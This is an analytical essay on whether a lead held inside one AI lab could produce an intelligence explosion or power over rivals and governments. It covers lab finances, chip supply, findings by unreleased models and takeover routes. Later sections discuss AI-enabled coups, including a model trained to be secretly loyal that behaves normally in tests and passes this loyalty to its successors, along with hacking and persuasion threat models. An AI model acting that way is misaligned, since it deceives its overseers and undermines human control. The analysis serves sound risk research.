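He also pointed out that breakthroughs in learning methods have often spread beyond their original use. Researchers invented the Transformer architecture for translation, and it now generates images too. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the models became useful in many other fields. Patel expects automated research to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, producing AI that is broadly capable in the way people are.

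This is a good answer to the charge that an isolated lab would have nothing reliable to aim at, but a less convincing one to Reed's worry about missing practice. Patel's proposed measures all concern text, games or problems with known answers, and he concedes that GPT-6 still cannot do his video editor's job. The steep fall in loss that Cotra and Denain analysed has the same limitation, since OpenAI measured it on its own code, and a model could get much better at predicting that code without learning how to run a factory.

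### What the pretraining study found

Patel's reply draws on an experiment that he and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, published in September. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) examines how much of the improvement in pretraining between 2019 and 2025 came from better data and how much from better models.

For each year, they took an openly published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained small models with various amounts of compute, combining recipes and data from different years, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because the training texts differed too much for a fair comparison of how well each model predicted text.

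At the largest compute budget, 10^19 arithmetic operations, six years of better data made training 12 times as efficient, meaning a model could reach the same score with a twelfth of the compute. Better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so a lab did not need the newest recipe to benefit from the newest data.

Reed could cite the result as evidence for his existing view that data matters more than clever algorithms. But the improvements in data came from collecting and filtering web text, not from following people around at work. In 2019 the public collection consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, about 9 billion tokens (pieces of words). By 2025 researchers were collecting text from the whole web and training programs to predict which pages would improve a model. Machine-learning researchers can do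 this without expertise in law or medicine. Greenblatt told Patel that automated researchers could try many selections of data, train a model on each and keep the best.

Patel and Han warn against reading too much into the ratio. Careful selection helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste on bad text. The main contribution of better model designs may have been to make very large training runs possible at all, which an experiment with small models cannot show. They also did not test synthetic data, meaning text that AI generates for training. If synthetic data cannot extend the supply of text, filtering the same web pages more carefully will eventually stop helping. The study is good evidence that labs have improved their data without wide adoption of AI, but it does not show that they can keep doing so in fields with few records on the web.

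A more direct test would have to exclude several kinds of work from training, such as negotiating contracts or managing a warehouse. The lab would withhold both records of that work and practice environments for it, let AI improve the model with everything else, including simulations, and then give the model real work in those fields. The lab would have to rely on outside experts or actual results to judge how well the model did, because Reed distrusts the lab's own scores.

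The key measure would be how much real practice each new model needed to match a skilled person. If that amount fell to about what a human trainee needs, Reed's main argument would fail, and a lab could acquire new skills soon after leaving the data centre. If every field still required thousands of new examples from experts, automated AI research would not be enough. It is also quite possible that models would learn office work quickly and physical or political work slowly.

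### Customers' money and investors' money

Even a lab that needed no more data would have to pay for compute. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites accounts, reported by the writer Ed Zitron and verified by the Financial Times, which show that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025. Customers therefore covered about 38% of its costs, and it had to find the rest elsewhere. Close to half of its total spending went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

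In contrast, customers were paying for nearly all of Anthropic's operations by the third quarter of 2026, including research on its next models. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for July to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, based on accounts the company had to publish when it sold shares to the public. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation that it had rented $5 billion of compute at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts. Anthropic had also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

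Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, explained the change on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. A megawatt of compute costs a lab about $10 million to $15 million, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one, so it can spend the difference on training.

Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 give a rough idea of how little of its compute customers use. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports the total in its title, which would leave about $6.5 billion for research and everything else. Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone, which is more than EconoTimes' total, so the two press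 accounts are not fully consistent. On either set of figures, Anthropic spent far more on developing models than on running them for customers.

Anthropic also has large reserves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the October filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. In November Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received another $91.6 billion from selling shares to the public and about $26 billion from a private sale to seven companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft.

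| Anthropic's finances in 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, January to September | $33.2 billion |
| Cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September | $146.6 billion |
| New money from investors in November | $117.6 billion |
| Commitments to buy or lease, nearly all for compute and infrastructure | $895.4 billion |

In November, investors gave Anthropic about three and a half times as much as customers had paid it in nine months. That money and its September reserves would cover expenses at the third-quarter rate of $17.5 billion for almost four years, even if Anthropic lost every customer. But expenses rose by about 65% from the second quarter to the third. If they kept rising that fast, the money would last less than a year.

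A lab in this position could afford to keep a new model to itself for some months, perhaps long enough for the fast take-off that Kokotajlo expects, but not indefinitely. Anthropic's commitments extend over about two decades and amount to roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company told investors that it has to increase revenue rapidly to meet them, but Kahn notes that many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

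Keeping a model secret also costs more the longer it lasts. Dylan Patel points out that when labs do not release their best models, rivals catch up with the ones on sale, so the labs earn less revenue from each megawatt of computing power. The labs then find it harder to outbid other buyers for new chips. Investors might also stop funding them, since revenue growth is one reason they buy the shares. But Mowshowitz describes recursive self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan, and the company claims that without it, rivals will win. Investors who believe this might accept lower sales for a while.

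### How few customers could be enough

A lab can earn a lot from customers while most of the economy hardly uses its products. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Rijo reports that about 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over the preceding twelve months, and about 1,900 had each brought in more than $1 million. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year.

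Much of the growth came from customers Anthropic already had. It reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning roughly that the same customers were spending nine times as much as a year before. A lab can therefore increase its revenue through heavier use by existing customers instead of wider adoption.

Software is an especially important source of revenue. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) put income from Claude Code, its programming tool, at more than $2.5 billion a year, with 54% of the business coding market. It warned that Anthropic's revenue would suffer if this market stopped growing or split among specialised tools. Dylan Patel also names the trading firm Jane Street as one of Anthropic's biggest customers, and mentions a rumour that Meta once accounted for as much as 10% of Anthropic's business. These are rich, technically skilled companies that can adopt AI much faster than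 a court or a school can.

Such customers spent enough to pay for Anthropic's research in 2026, but it is less clear whether they can support the next stage. Dylan Patel expects the industry to invest about $2 trillion in chips, data centres and energy in 2027, while the labs take in hundreds of billions of dollars. Investors and large technology companies can cover the difference for a time, but they will eventually want a return. Software firms and traders may not be able to provide that return alone, especially if competition keeps lowering prices. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth in one quarter.

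The longer labs take to reach superintelligence, the more they need AI to spread through the wider economy. If Kokotajlo is right about 2027, coding and finance have probably already paid for most of the work. If Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation is closer to the truth, either many other industries must become heavy users first or investors must wait a very long time for their returns.

### Chips, power and construction

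A lab cannot immediately turn money into compute, because it needs chips from a small number of manufacturers, buildings to put them in and electricity to run them. The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Dylan Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each started the year with about 2,000 megawatts and would end it with more than 5,000.

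The chips depend on a long chain of suppliers. According to Dwarkesh Patel, 1,000 megawatts of Nvidia's recent chips require about 55,000 wafers of advanced processors and 170,000 wafers of memory. The factories that make the processors need machines from the Dutch company ASML, which needs extremely precise mirrors from Carl Zeiss. By Patel's rough calculation, $6 billion invested in chip factories could produce another 1,000 megawatts of chips every year, and each such batch now brings in about $100 billion of revenue a year.

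Dylan Patel thinks that suppliers will expand with returns like that, but that it will take years, because news of higher demand moves slowly down the supply chain and each company has to be convinced. He expects ASML to make roughly 100 of its most advanced machines in 2030. More money could raise this number, but he doubts that the labs will pay suppliers like Zeiss to expand in the next couple of years, since everyone in the industry is short of capital.

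Supply is nevertheless growing fast by ordinary standards. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026), it found that the total capacity to run AI agents, across all chips sold to date, had grown faster, largely because newer chips run agents better.

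The leading labs can increase their compute faster than the total supply grows by outbidding other buyers. OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about a third of new compute in 2026, and Dylan Patel expects them to take half by the end of 2027. If both kept tripling their capacity each year, they would each have more than 50,000 megawatts by the end of 2028. That would require them to buy 70 to 80% of all new compute, probably at several times today's price. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the chip industry.

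Labs' suppliers also influence what they do. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic rents most of its compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its investors, customers and competitors. Anthropic warned investors that these companies might put their own needs first. It has begun to set up data centres for its own use, but other firms will supply the land and power and manage the buildings. Chip makers and cloud companies received shares in the private share sale, but these generally carry no vote, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so their considerable power over Anthropic comes mainly from supplying its compute.

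### Whether the existing chips would be enough

A software-only intelligence explosion by definition needs no new hardware, so the slow supply of chips cannot rule one out. If AI research accelerated as quickly as *AI 2027* describes, the explosion would be over before a chip factory ordered at the start could produce anything. How far AI advanced would depend on how much compute the lab already had and how easily labour could substitute for compute.

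A lab could also move the chips that serve its customers to research. The first-half accounts suggest that this would increase Anthropic's research compute by a little over a third, if it spent about $2.4 billion on serving customers and $6.5 billion on other computing. Anthropic would also lose its revenue. The gain could be larger for a lab that uses a larger share of its chips to serve customers.

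New chips would keep arriving during the explosion under contracts the lab had already signed. The two leading labs more than doubled their compute in 2026, and newer chips do three to five times as much work per unit of power as the previous generation. A lab that began an explosion in such a year would have much more compute at the end than at the start, even if nobody built more factories in response. This makes a short explosion easier than it is in the model with a fixed stock of chips, but the lab would still depend on outside companies to deliver the hardware and keep the power on.

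Existing chips would help less in a longer take-off. If research slowed after a few doublings because experiments needed more compute, the lab would have to wait for factories and power stations, unless AI could speed up their construction with robots. The lab would also have to keep paying for the factories and power stations. An explosion inside one lab is therefore most plausible if it takes about a year or less, because the lab could then rely on cash reserves and chips already on order.

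## What unreleased and restricted models have already done

No lab has had an intelligence explosion, but in 2026 several models that the public could not use had effects outside the labs that built them. Their proofs, attacks on encryption and lists of software flaws spread, though the models themselves hardly did. How far each result went depended largely on how many other people had to act on it.

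### Mathematics and computer science

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than n. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with more such pairs than it allows. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) reports that the model was internal and that OpenAI gave several mathematicians early access to the result. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, called it a milestone in AI mathematics. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that it was the first result an AI had produced by itself that excited him for its own sake. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Anyone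 could then build on the theorem without access to the model.

OpenAI's later results settled more famous questions. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* describes how an unreleased model solved the Millennium Prize problem that impressed Patel. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. The model proved that the equations break down in certain situations. The newspaper adds that the problem has no clear practical value, so the proof is unlikely to improve weather forecasts.

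On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of another Millennium Prize problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026), but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it rests on. Physicists had been calculating with the theory for decades without such a proof. The proof gives those calculations a firmer foundation, but doesn't by itself let anyone build something new.

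The Exponential Time Hypothesis sounds more practical, because it concerns how long computers need to solve a problem. In the logic problem 3-SAT, a computer looks for true-or-false values of n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n steps. Under the hypothesis, even the best method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. OpenAI published a refutation on the same day as the Yang–Mills proof. The refutation came from an internal system, according to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026).

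A day later, Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which gives a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. The method can count all the solutions as well as find one. An internal research version of Claude had found the core of it on 16 October, with no human input. The website that hosts the paper labels it as mostly AI-written and says people understand "some parts" of the text. But Anthropic had also translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so other researchers could rely on the result before they fully understood it. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

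The refutation removed the support for many theorems that assumed the hypothesis, but it did not give anyone a faster program. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm that achieves the main result simply tries every combination unless a problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms, so the algorithm is no better than exhaustive search on any problem that fits in a computer's memory.

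A little evidence suggests that these results depended on models the public did not have. In 2016 Yuen, a researcher in quantum information, proved that when players who share quantum entanglement play many copies of a game at once, their chance of winning every copy falls as the number of copies grows. Yuen could not show that it falls exponentially, which OpenAI eventually proved. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalls giving the problem to GPT-5.5 about a month earlier, without much progress. This is only a rough measure of the gap between public and unreleased models, since it was one person's attempt with one public model, and OpenAI may also have used far more compute.

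A private model can change what mathematicians know within days or weeks. Outside mathematics, private models have so far mainly changed people's expectations of AI, including Patel's belief that labs will soon automate their own research.

### Published attacks on encryption

Mathematical results have more immediate uses in cryptography, because a code's security depends on nobody knowing a quick way to solve some mathematical problem. Anthropic's first notable results of this kind came from Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had released only to selected organisations. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that the model had weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which browsers use to check that they have reached an authentic website. The model had also weakened a cut-down version of the widely used cipher AES, but neither result put any system in use at risk.

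HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the attack became public. The newsletter qtonicquantum notes that this figure can mislead, because Anthropic had shared the attack with them in June, which gave them weeks to check it. The case is still striking because other experts had been free to attack HAWK since 2022, and it had passed two rounds of their review. The designers could act so quickly partly because HAWK was only a candidate standard, so they didn't have to persuade any bank or browser maker to replace it.

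An internal research version of Claude found the lattice results that Anthropic published on 30 November, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use, so the US standards agency NIST has approved replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. Organisations have begun to adopt two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which rely on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. One of the four papers describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack these two standards, and the other three support the security of lattice-based systems.

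Anthropic had shown the work to several outside cryptographers two weeks earlier, and their assessment appeared on the same day as the papers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the attack matters in theory but is useless in practice. For a lattice made of k components of size n, the attack takes roughly n^(p(k) × log n) steps, where p(k) is a polynomial in k. If k stays fixed while n grows, the number of steps rises far more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA do the reverse, keeping n at 256 and adding components to reach higher security levels. Even their smallest versions would require far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with about 300 digits. Older attacks need vastly less computation than that, and even they are far beyond practical reach.

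The panel expects others to improve the attack soon, though it doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. It recommended that organisations continue to adopt the new standards, choose the highest security level they can, and combine schemes that rest on different mathematics. It also asked NIST to approve more alternatives. On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. One lab's finding therefore led a national agency to re-examine and publicly defend its standards, but nobody had to replace anything.

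CIRG also mentions that OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had already led to attacks on structured lattices using ordinary computers. The attacks take only slightly less than exponential time, but they show that a theorem with no direct use can lead to results in another field within about a month.

### Weaknesses the labs have not published

A more serious warning came on 2 December, and many people confused it with the lattice papers. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA still told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum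 cryptography. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call the same day.

Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two labs had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The labs said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had told the government promptly and consulted it about what to make public and when. The Financial Times had reported the labs' role two days earlier, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

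Outsiders cannot check this finding as they could a published proof, but it has some independent support. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and quite different from the lattice research. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the British agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse would not say which algorithms had the weakness or whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

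Those two details largely determine how urgent the problem is. If an attack works on ordinary computers, the old systems must be replaced without waiting for quantum computers to arrive. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues. Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company had been briefed by the government or the labs, advised people to assume that the weaknesses affect both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods protecting the web. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on common elliptic curves using ordinary computers. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. All of this is speculation or secondhand, and Soghoian understands that the people who know the details have promised to keep them secret.

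Investors reacted before they knew the details. Cryptocurrencies plunged and shares of cybersecurity firms soared, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). *Prince* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Bitcoin, which uses elliptic-curve signatures, fell to a two-year low. But rumours had been circulating for two weeks, including false claims that AI had broken RSA, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to the discovery.

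This case comes closer than the others to what the lab-first view predicts. Models that hardly anyone could use produced something important enough to change government policy, and agencies didn't need to adopt AI to be affected. A small group of companies and officials decided what the public would learn.

However, the remedy depends on a very large number of people, because every organisation that uses the old methods has to find them in its systems, install replacements and test that everything still works. Anthropic and OpenAI know exactly what the weaknesses are and employ some of the world's best engineers, but even they expect to need until the first half of 2027 to finish their own move. They will complete critical systems sooner, and had previously planned to take several years over the whole move. Companies with older equipment and fewer experts will probably need longer. Soghoian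 warns that a rushed change could take important systems offline, and compares it to the work on the Y2K date bug without the years of planning. NIST intends to set earlier dates for retiring the old methods, but organisations will still need enough staff to meet them.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Encryption can fail because of weaknesses in the mathematics or because programmers make mistakes when they turn an algorithm into code. Claude had found such coding mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries, which are shared collections of code for encrypting data. Coding mistakes are common in all kinds of software. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in important programs before attackers had similar models.

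Finding the flaws has proved much faster than repairing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that the programs' maintainers had been told about, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. The true share could be higher, because some of the reports were probably recent and a maintainer may repair a flaw before anyone updates the ledger.

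Still, a backlog would make sense, because a model can examine many programs at once, while each program's maintainer has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, write a correction and make sure it doesn't break anything else. Users are not safe until they install the new version, and the ledger's count of fixes doesn't show how many have. AI could help with much of this work, and a company that controls its own software can move faster than a volunteer who maintains a free library. But a model that was better at finding flaws would lengthen the backlog unless repairs sped up too.

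The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how well models can use the same skills to attack. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), it reports that both OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The network was hardened, and the testers had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until Mythos Preview did in April.

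The public can use these OpenAI models only with safeguards, which were switched off for the institute's tests. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the tests don't show how the models would fare against a security team that noticed the intrusion and responded. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended. The tests are still strong evidence of rapid progress in what the models can do, and the institute thinks they support OpenAI's own "Critical" cyber rating for both. They didn't affect anyone outside the test, though a government might find such an ability useful.

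### Why some effects came faster than others

The cases vary less in how capable the models were than in what other people had to do with the results.

| What the model produced | Who had to act | How far the effect went |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs in mathematics and computer science | A few experts, often helped by a proof-checking program | The field accepted the results within days or weeks |
| The attack on HAWK | The scheme's designers | They withdrew it within a day of publication |
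| The attack on lattice standards | A panel of cryptographers and NIST | They kept the standards and advised extra precautions |
| Undisclosed weaknesses in current encryption | Governments first, then everyone who uses the old methods | Official advice changed within months, but replacement will take much longer |
| Lists of software flaws | Maintainers, then users | About 4% had a recorded fix by November |

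Effects came fastest when the result was information that a few people could check immediately. A proof in Lean is an extreme example, because a computer does the checking and nobody has to trust the lab. Effects came more slowly when many organisations had to change something, even though the information had reached them quickly. In Narayanan and Kapoor's scheme, both the fast and slow cases skipped the stages of making a product and winning its first users, but the slow cases still had to go through the last stage, in which organisations change how they work.

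This partly supports both views. Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that the slow stage stayed slow, even when the discovery was alarming and governments were urging people to hurry. The AI Futures Project can reply that a few people inside two labs set off a costly change across much of the internet, on a timetable that nobody outside had chosen. But the move to post-quantum cryptography was already under way because of quantum computers, and human cryptographers had designed the replacements. Without that preparation, the same discovery would have been far more dangerous and the response slower.

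None of the cases amounts to an economic transformation. The proofs have not yet raised anyone's output, and the work on encryption and software flaws mostly protects what people already have. A company may spend a great deal replacing weakened encryption without becoming more productive. Some of the mathematics may prove useful later, but it would then have to go through the usual stages of product development.

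The evidence for a strategic transformation is also thin. No lab or government is known to have used these findings to overcome a rival. Two labs refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within a day of each other, and the same two separately found weaknesses in current encryption, so neither had such knowledge to itself long enough to gain a lasting advantage.

But we know about these cases because the labs chose to publish them or tell the government. A lab or intelligence agency that wanted to exploit a weakness would keep it secret, so the public record would tend to leave out the cases with the greatest strategic value. Soghoian notes that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses the labs reported. If it did, it could have exploited them for years without outsiders noticing.

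## Whether a lead held inside a lab gives power over rivals and governments

OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about the weaknesses they had found in current encryption. A lab that wanted power could have exploited those weaknesses instead, but how much it could have gained depends on whom it wanted to overcome. The most demanding standard comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses a narrower standard, a decisive military advantage over states that lack superintelligence. A company that only wanted to control its own government might not need either advantage.

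Any such advantage is relative to what rivals have. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The owner also has to be willing and able to use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't use them to dominate the Soviet Union. Some people think it could have, while others reply that it had few bombs at first and that the Soviet Union had just survived losing a large part of its territory and army.

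### Hacking, weapons and persuasion

Hacking requires the least outside help. The lab only needs its own model, because its targets have already connected their systems to the internet. OpenAI's newest models can already break into a hardened company network, at least in a simulation with no defenders. A lab with much better models might steal its rivals' research, read officials' messages or shut down a power grid. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a more ambitious use, cyberattacks that leave an enemy completely unable to retaliate.

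But armies are harder to disable this way than businesses. Jake Steckler, a researcher at GovAI, once commanded a US Army company with about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. Steckler (2026) writes in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of this, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. The US military generally keeps its equipment offline and physically secure, and people operate it. Police and soldiers can also reach a lab's offices and data centres, which are often in the country it would be attacking. So a lab could do enormous damage by hacking and still be unable to make the government obey.

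A lab might try to overcome this by designing better weapons. Aschenbrenner compares the possible result to the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition was perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology and won quickly. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, considers it plausible that a company with exclusive access to a vast superintelligent workforce could rapidly develop weapons that threaten the US military.

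A lab with a design for a weapon would still have to build it. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, notes that the physics of nuclear fission has been in textbooks for nearly a century. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The rest mostly lack the enriched uranium and precision equipment, which other countries can keep from them. Drones need much less exotic materials, but according to Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, the United States could mass-produce autonomous drones only with a huge expansion of manufacturing and with substitutes, which don't yet exist, for Chinese components. A company that tried to build an arsenal on its own would have to buy or take over factories, or persuade many people to work in them, and it would be hard to hide any of this from a government.

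An AI that gained power through persuasion would not need factories. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats whether a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage through propaganda and manipulation alone as an open research question. The AI would need an audience, but a few senior officials who trusted its advice might be enough, as with Agent-5 in *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be much more persuasive than trained people. Even if they are wrong, convincing a president would not be enough. Steckler points out that the armed forces would still have to comply if political leaders ordered them to stand down.

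### Taking over a state from within

Someone who already commands an army, or supplies its AI, may not need to defeat it to seize power. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research group Forethought. They begin by noting that even dictators need soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can check a ruler's power by refusing to cooperate, going on strike or warning others. In August 1991, for instance, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempted coup in Moscow collapsed within three days.

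AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this check, because a leader could replace people who might refuse an order with systems trained to obey it. Plotters would also have fewer people to persuade, pay or frighten, and fewer who might leak the plan.

A head of state could do this openly, by insisting that government AI systems follow the head of state's orders even when they break the law. Somebody at a lab would have to do it secretly, and might train a model to be loyal to them but behave normally in tests until the critical moment. If the model later helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and the armed forces might buy one of those successors without knowing about it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry that a few people at a lab could keep to themselves models that are better than everyone else's at planning, hacking and weapons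 development. These people would have the equivalent of a vast expert staff that wouldn't object to what they were doing.

Cotra adds that a government might come to depend on the leading company for protection against that company's own AI. For example, if only Claude could detect what Claude was doing, police and soldiers would have to trust it. A government that relied on a model secretly loyal to the company's chief executive would in effect be staffed by double agents. Cotra suggests forcing companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Outsiders would have to verify both. Compulsory sale would use diffusion as a safeguard, because other people could at least defend themselves with the same model.

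An AI-assisted coup would require very little adoption of AI across the economy but a good deal in the military. The evidence on how fast the US military is adopting AI is mixed. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's generative AI platform gained 1.7 million active users in about six months, more than 42% of everyone in the department. The author works for Google Public Sector, which helped to supply the platform, and has an interest in calling it a success. The number is still remarkable for an organisation known for being slow. But these users have mostly been processing documents and building assistants for office work, which doesn't give AI control of any weapons.

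Maven, a system that helps the US military choose targets, brings AI closer to the fighting. According to an official cited by Steckler, possibly secondhand, older image-recognition software raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its war with Iran. But Steckler sees neither strategic success nor a change in how America fights, and people still decide what to do with the targets.

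Autonomous weapons are further behind. Ukraine's cheap AI guidance can raise the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%, but every drone there still needs at least one human pilot. Many pilots now steer by fibre-optic cable because the enemy can jam radio links. A drone that made its own decisions would solve that problem, but the best object-recognition models that fit on such small devices do about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. The military is also slow to change, and took twelve years to replace its fitness test. Steckler thinks a total war with an equal such as China would remove most of these barriers, though some technical and industrial ones would remain.

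These delays are strong evidence against AI controlling the whole US military within a year or two, but weaker evidence against a coup. The military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, but past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces stayed out. A few automated units near the capital, which no army has yet, could therefore matter more than the average rate of adoption.

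| Route to power | Who has to adopt AI first | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Only the lab | Most weapons are offline, and people operate them |
| New weapons | The lab, plus factories and their suppliers | Production takes time and is hard to hide |
| Persuasion | A few officials, or a large public audience | People may refuse, including those lower down |
| Secretly loyal military AI | An army that lets AI control some of its weapons | Armies have barely begun to do this |
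| Replacing soldiers and officials | Much of one government | Institutions change slowly, and staff can resist |

### Christiano's scenario

Paul Christiano, who once argued for a gradual take-off, now thinks AI could take over very soon. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on 16 November, he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. He put the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed without precautions. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he spoke as a private citizen.

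The one-in-three chance is conditional on nobody slowing down and the 10% is not, so we can't divide one by the other to find how dangerous Christiano thinks superintelligence would be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's message as a 50% chance of disaster if the labs press ahead as fast as they can. Christiano's timeline is short even by the standards of people who take an intelligence explosion seriously. Erdil's figure of about 20%, from the debate Patel hosted later that month, covers a period twice as long.

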